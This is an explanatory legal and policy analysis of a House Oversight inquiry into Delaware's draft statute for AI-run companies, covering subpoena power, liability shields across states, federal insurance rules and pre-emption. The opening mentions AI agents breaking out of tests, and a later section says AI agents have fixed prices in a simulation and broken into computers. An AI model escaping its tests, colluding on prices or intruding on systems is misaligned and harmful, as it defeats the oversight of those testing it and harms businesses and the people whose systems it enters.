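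In August 2026, after AI agents had broken out of tests, House Democrats wanted OpenAI to answer 23 questions and AI chief executives to testify under oath, which only the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, could arrange, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*. OpenAI and Anthropic sent some information, but Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026) says neither met the standard he had asked for. As members of the minority party, the Democrats couldn't subpoena the rest.

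### What makes a subpoena valid

Congress can demand evidence only for a legislative purpose. The leading case is *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927), in which a banker had refused to testify to a Senate committee about the Justice Department under his brother, a former Attorney General. The US Supreme Court held that Congress may compel evidence it needs to legislate, and that the inquiry qualified because Congress could pass laws on its subject. In *Watkins v. United States* (1957), the Court added that Congress has no power to expose people's affairs for the sake of exposure.

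*Trump v. Mazars* (2020) set a stricter test for congressional subpoenas of a president's personal papers. House committees had subpoenaed Donald Trump's accountants and banks for his financial records. The Court told judges to consider whether Congress could get the information elsewhere, whether the subpoena was broader than necessary, how well the committee had explained its legislative purpose, and how much the subpoena would burden the president.

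Comer warned that his inquiry could lead to federal legislation, TechSpot reported, and that warning would help him meet the basic test. Congress can regulate companies that trade across state lines, so it has a clear reason to ask how safe AI-run companies are. Comer would find it harder to justify demanding emails about who suggested which clause. Delaware could argue that Congress should not supervise how a state writes its bills. Comer could answer that Congress should know whether AI firms are writing state rules before it decides whether to replace those rules. He would probably win against a private witness, because judges seldom question a committee's stated purpose.

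### Subpoenaing a governor

Comer often writes to governors. In December 2025 he sought documents from Tim Walz of Minnesota, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Chairman Comer Launches Investigation into Massive Fraud in Minnesota’s Social Services System* (2025). The committee also lists a March 2026 letter to Gavin Newsom of California about fraud in hospice programs. Both inquiries concerned programs that rely heavily on federal money, which Congress has an obvious interest in tracing. The AIC is not known to have federal funding, so Comer's case for obtaining Delaware's records depends more on the prospect of a new law.

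Governors sometimes cooperate without a subpoena. Tim Walz of Minnesota, JB Pritzker of Illinois and Kathy Hochul of New York accepted Comer's invitation to testify about immigration in June 2025. A different House committee subpoenaed Walz in September 2024 over the theft of federal money for children's meals, but that Congress ended four months later without a contempt vote.

No court has settled whether a House committee can force a sitting governor to comply with a subpoena. When the House Un-American Activities Committee subpoenaed Governor James Byrnes of South Carolina in 1953, he refused to go to Washington, and no court ruled on the dispute. The closest case is *Tobin v. United States* (1962). The governors of New York and New Jersey had told Austin Tobin, who ran the two states' Port Authority, to withhold internal records from a House subcommittee. A trial court convicted him of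 contempt. The appeals court reversed the conviction because the House hadn't clearly authorized such a broad search, so it avoided the constitutional question.

Meyer would probably argue that states are sovereign and that a governor's papers deserve at least some of the protection that *Mazars* gave a president's. The comparison is imperfect because the Court in *Mazars* was worried about rivalry between two branches of the federal government, but a judge could still apply similar tests out of respect for the states. Meyer might also claim sovereign immunity, which shields states from many lawsuits. States can't use it against the United States, but it is uncertain whether a House committee suing by itself counts as the United States.

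Comer could avoid most of these problems by subpoenaing Norm Ai instead. As a private company, it can't claim state sovereignty, and its emails with Delaware officials would help show how much it influenced the plan. But it probably wouldn't have the Secretary of State's estimates of how much capital an AIC needs.

If the bill passed, a later committee might want data from the tests. The Delaware House draft doesn't list Congress among the bodies that may see companies' records (§ 8011(b)). A valid federal subpoena would normally override a state secrecy rule, but the omission would give officials another reason to delay.

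### Comer's time is running out

Democrats won control of the House in November 2026, and the current Congress ends at noon on January 3, 2027. Comer will then lose the chair and its subpoena power, and any subpoena he has issued will lapse because each House is legally a new body. As of early December he has about four weeks left, which is far too little time to litigate a subpoena. In the *Mazars* dispute, the committee issued its subpoena in April 2019, had to reissue it when a new Congress began in 2021, and settled only in September 2022.

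Robert Garcia, a California Democrat, is due to take over as chairman of the House Oversight Committee, according to House Oversight Democrats' *Incoming Oversight Chairman Robert Garcia Statement After Democrats Secure Majority* (2026). Neither he nor any other Democrat in Congress appears to have taken a public position on the AIC. His announced priorities are other matters. Neukam (2026), in *Democrats Vow 'Day One' Epstein Hearings if They Flip House*, reported plans to investigate Jeffrey Epstein, the Trump family's business and cuts to the federal workforce. After the election, Garcia told Trump administration officials to "lawyer up", as Aragon (2026) reported in *US Rep. Garcia outlines investigative priorities as next House Oversight Chair*.

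Garcia's interest in AI has so far been mainly in how the administration uses it. Two days after Comer wrote to Meyer, Garcia and Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the Judiciary Committee, wrote to Trump about his reported use of the chatbot Grok. They told him that his prompts and Grok's answers were government property (House Judiciary Democrats, 2026).

As a Democratic chairman, Garcia would have little partisan reason to pursue a Democratic governor, and he could drop the inquiry. But Democrats frustrated by OpenAI's answers in August might share Comer's concern about owners escaping liability. They could pursue that concern without adopting his accusations against Delaware, for example by holding a hearing on AI-run companies in general. Comer could keep writing letters as a member of the minority, but he couldn't compel answers.

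### How Delaware's shield could reach other states

The best argument for Congress to get involved is that Delaware's choices could affect people who can't vote in Delaware. Company law is mostly state law, and under the internal affairs doctrine, American courts usually apply the law of the state where a company was formed to disputes among its owners and managers. A company that operates in 50 states therefore doesn't have to follow 50 sets of rules about who may vote or receive profits.

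Courts generally use the law of the state where a company was formed to decide whether an owner must pay the company's debts, even when the debt is owed to an injured stranger, who isn't part of the company's internal affairs. Many states have put that rule for LLCs in a statute. Section 81-104 of the AIC draft would likewise apply Delaware law to an AIC's internal affairs, its member's liability for its debts, and its contracts unless they provide otherwise. Delaware law would also govern the AIC's own liability for torts, "unless principles governing choice of law require otherwise".

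That exception matters because courts usually apply the law of the place where an injury happened. Suppose an AIC's robot hits a cyclist in Ohio and causes $3 million of harm, but the AIC has only $0.8 million. Ohio law would normally decide whether the AIC was at fault and how much it owes. If the Ohio court followed § 81-104(2), Delaware law would decide whether the owner must pay the remaining $2.2 million. The cyclist, or an Ohio hospital with an unpaid bill, could bear that loss, while Delaware would collect the AIC's annual tax.

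Ohio law would also govern any claim over the owner's own carelessness, and exemptions from Delaware's rules wouldn't excuse the AIC from Ohio's traffic or licensing laws.

An Ohio court might also decline to treat an AIC like an LLC. Under the uniform LLC act, a state must respect the owner's protection under another state's law if the company would be an LLC had it been formed locally. The draft never describes an AIC as an LLC, so a judge in a state with that rule would have to decide whether a company that only software may manage fits the definition. Most judges would probably extend the protection by analogy, but Delaware could remove much of the doubt by declaring the AIC a type of LLC, as Wyoming did with its blockchain organizations.

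States have occasionally gone further by imposing their own rules on the owners of outside companies. California once made shareholders pay a proportionate share of a corporation's debts. In *Pinney v. Nelson* (1901), the US Supreme Court let it apply that rule to shareholders in a Colorado corporation whose charter provided for doing business in California. Although the precedent is old and state legislatures have since chosen to respect each other's companies, it suggests that a state worried about AICs could protect its residents without waiting for Congress.

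The shield would probably reach less far during the sandbox test than under a permanent law, which would make the problem much larger. Section 8003(a) describes the sandbox as giving access to "the market in this State", and the Sandbox Committee may make agreements with regulators elsewhere to let AICs operate there. But no clause clearly confines an AIC to Delaware, and an AI agent working online can harm a business anywhere.

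### Making owners liable under federal law

Congress could make an AIC's owner liable when the company breaks federal law, whatever Delaware's statute provides, but it would have to do so explicitly. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court considered when a parent company must pay to clean up a subsidiary's pollution under the 1980 hazardous waste law. The Court held that Congress hadn't abolished the ordinary protection for parents just by passing a broad environmental law. It also held that a parent is liable if it ran the polluting plant itself or if a court pierces the corporate veil.

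A federal clause could make the owner pay if an AI-run company fixes prices or breaks into computers. AI agents have already done both, though the price-fixing was in a simulation. The clause would not help the cyclist, whose claim rests on state law. For that, Congress would have to create a federal right to damages or prevent courts from applying the state liability shield to injuries caused by interstate business.

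### Requiring capital or insurance

Federal insurance rules for trucks offer a useful model. In 1980, Congress decided that interstate trucking firms must be able to pay for the accidents they cause. Most firms carrying ordinary freight in large trucks must have at least $750,000 of insurance, and the minimum rises to as much as $5 million for some hazardous cargo. The rules apply regardless of a firm's home state or legal form.

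A similar rule could cover every AI-run company, including those that don't choose to become AICs. Defining when software runs a company is hard, so Congress could apply the requirement to risky activities, such as operating delivery robots, and set a higher amount where no human reviews the decisions.

The $750,000 minimum in the trucking rules dates from the 1980s and covers much less of the cost of a serious injury today than it did then. A federal minimum for AI should therefore at least rise with inflation, and preferably also reflect evidence about actual losses. The federal rule should allow Delaware to require more.

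### Blocking the AIC altogether

Congress can't order Delaware's legislature to amend the draft or forbid it from passing the draft. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a 1992 law that barred states from authorizing sports betting. The Court treated a ban on passing a law the same as an order to pass one, and the Constitution doesn't let Congress give a state legislature either command.

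But Congress can regulate private people and companies directly, and a valid federal law of that kind pre-empts, or overrides, conflicting state law. A law providing that "no state may authorize an AI-run company" would closely resemble the one in *Murphy*. Courts would be much more likely to uphold a law that forbids businesses to operate across state lines under an AI manager unless a named human accepts responsibility. Under such a law, Delaware could still authorize the AIC, but few companies would have any use for it.

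A law carrying out Comer's threat to restrict "state AI initiatives" would therefore need careful drafting. A complete ban would be hard to justify on present evidence, since no AIC exists and the test would mostly exclude dealings with the public. Rules on capital would more directly address the risk that injured people go unpaid.

Congress has fewer obvious tools for Comer's competition complaint. Under *Parker v. Brown* (1943), federal antitrust law generally doesn't apply to a state's own policy decisions. That rule would probably protect Delaware if its legislature deliberately gave AICs an advantage, but it wouldn't excuse a private agreement among AI firms to exclude a rival. Congress could narrow the rule, but doing so would affect state regulation far beyond AI.

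### The wider fight over state AI laws

Recent proposals to pre-empt state AI laws have mostly aimed at states that regulate too much. In May 2025 the House passed a large budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing many of those laws, and Comer voted for the bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Republicans tried again that November, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025).

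On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones. Rep. Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, and colleagues wrote a letter proposing Colorado's AI Act as one of the burdensome laws, complaining of "sweeping compliance obligations". In February 2026, House Science Committee Republicans (2026) asked Congress's auditors to examine the growing number of federal and state rules. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, has contested each federal attempt since the order. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the group argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws.

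Congress hasn't passed a general pre-emption law. In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a three-year pause on state laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The pause would cover laws on AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). It probably wouldn't apply to Delaware's bill, which is mainly about how a company is organized and who pays its debts.

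Comer's inquiry doesn't fit this pattern, because he faults Delaware for being too permissive. Someone could consistently hold both views by wanting one national rule. But a law written to free AI companies from state regulation wouldn't necessarily affect the AIC. The ban proposed in 2025, which Comer voted for, exempted state laws that mainly removed legal obstacles to AI or helped people deploy it. Delaware could have argued that the AIC did that, so the ban might not have blocked its plan.

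The election has changed the prospects for federal legislation, but they remain uncertain. McDaniel (*Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, 2026) found more willingness to regulate in September but no quick path. Smith (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterms, though she thinks a federal standard could follow. Londono (*The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, 2026) points out that any bill must survive a veto from an administration that favours light regulation.

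Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so Democrats who wanted to make the owners of AI-run companies pay for more of the harm those companies cause would need many Republican votes. They could use Comer's argument to persuade members of his party.
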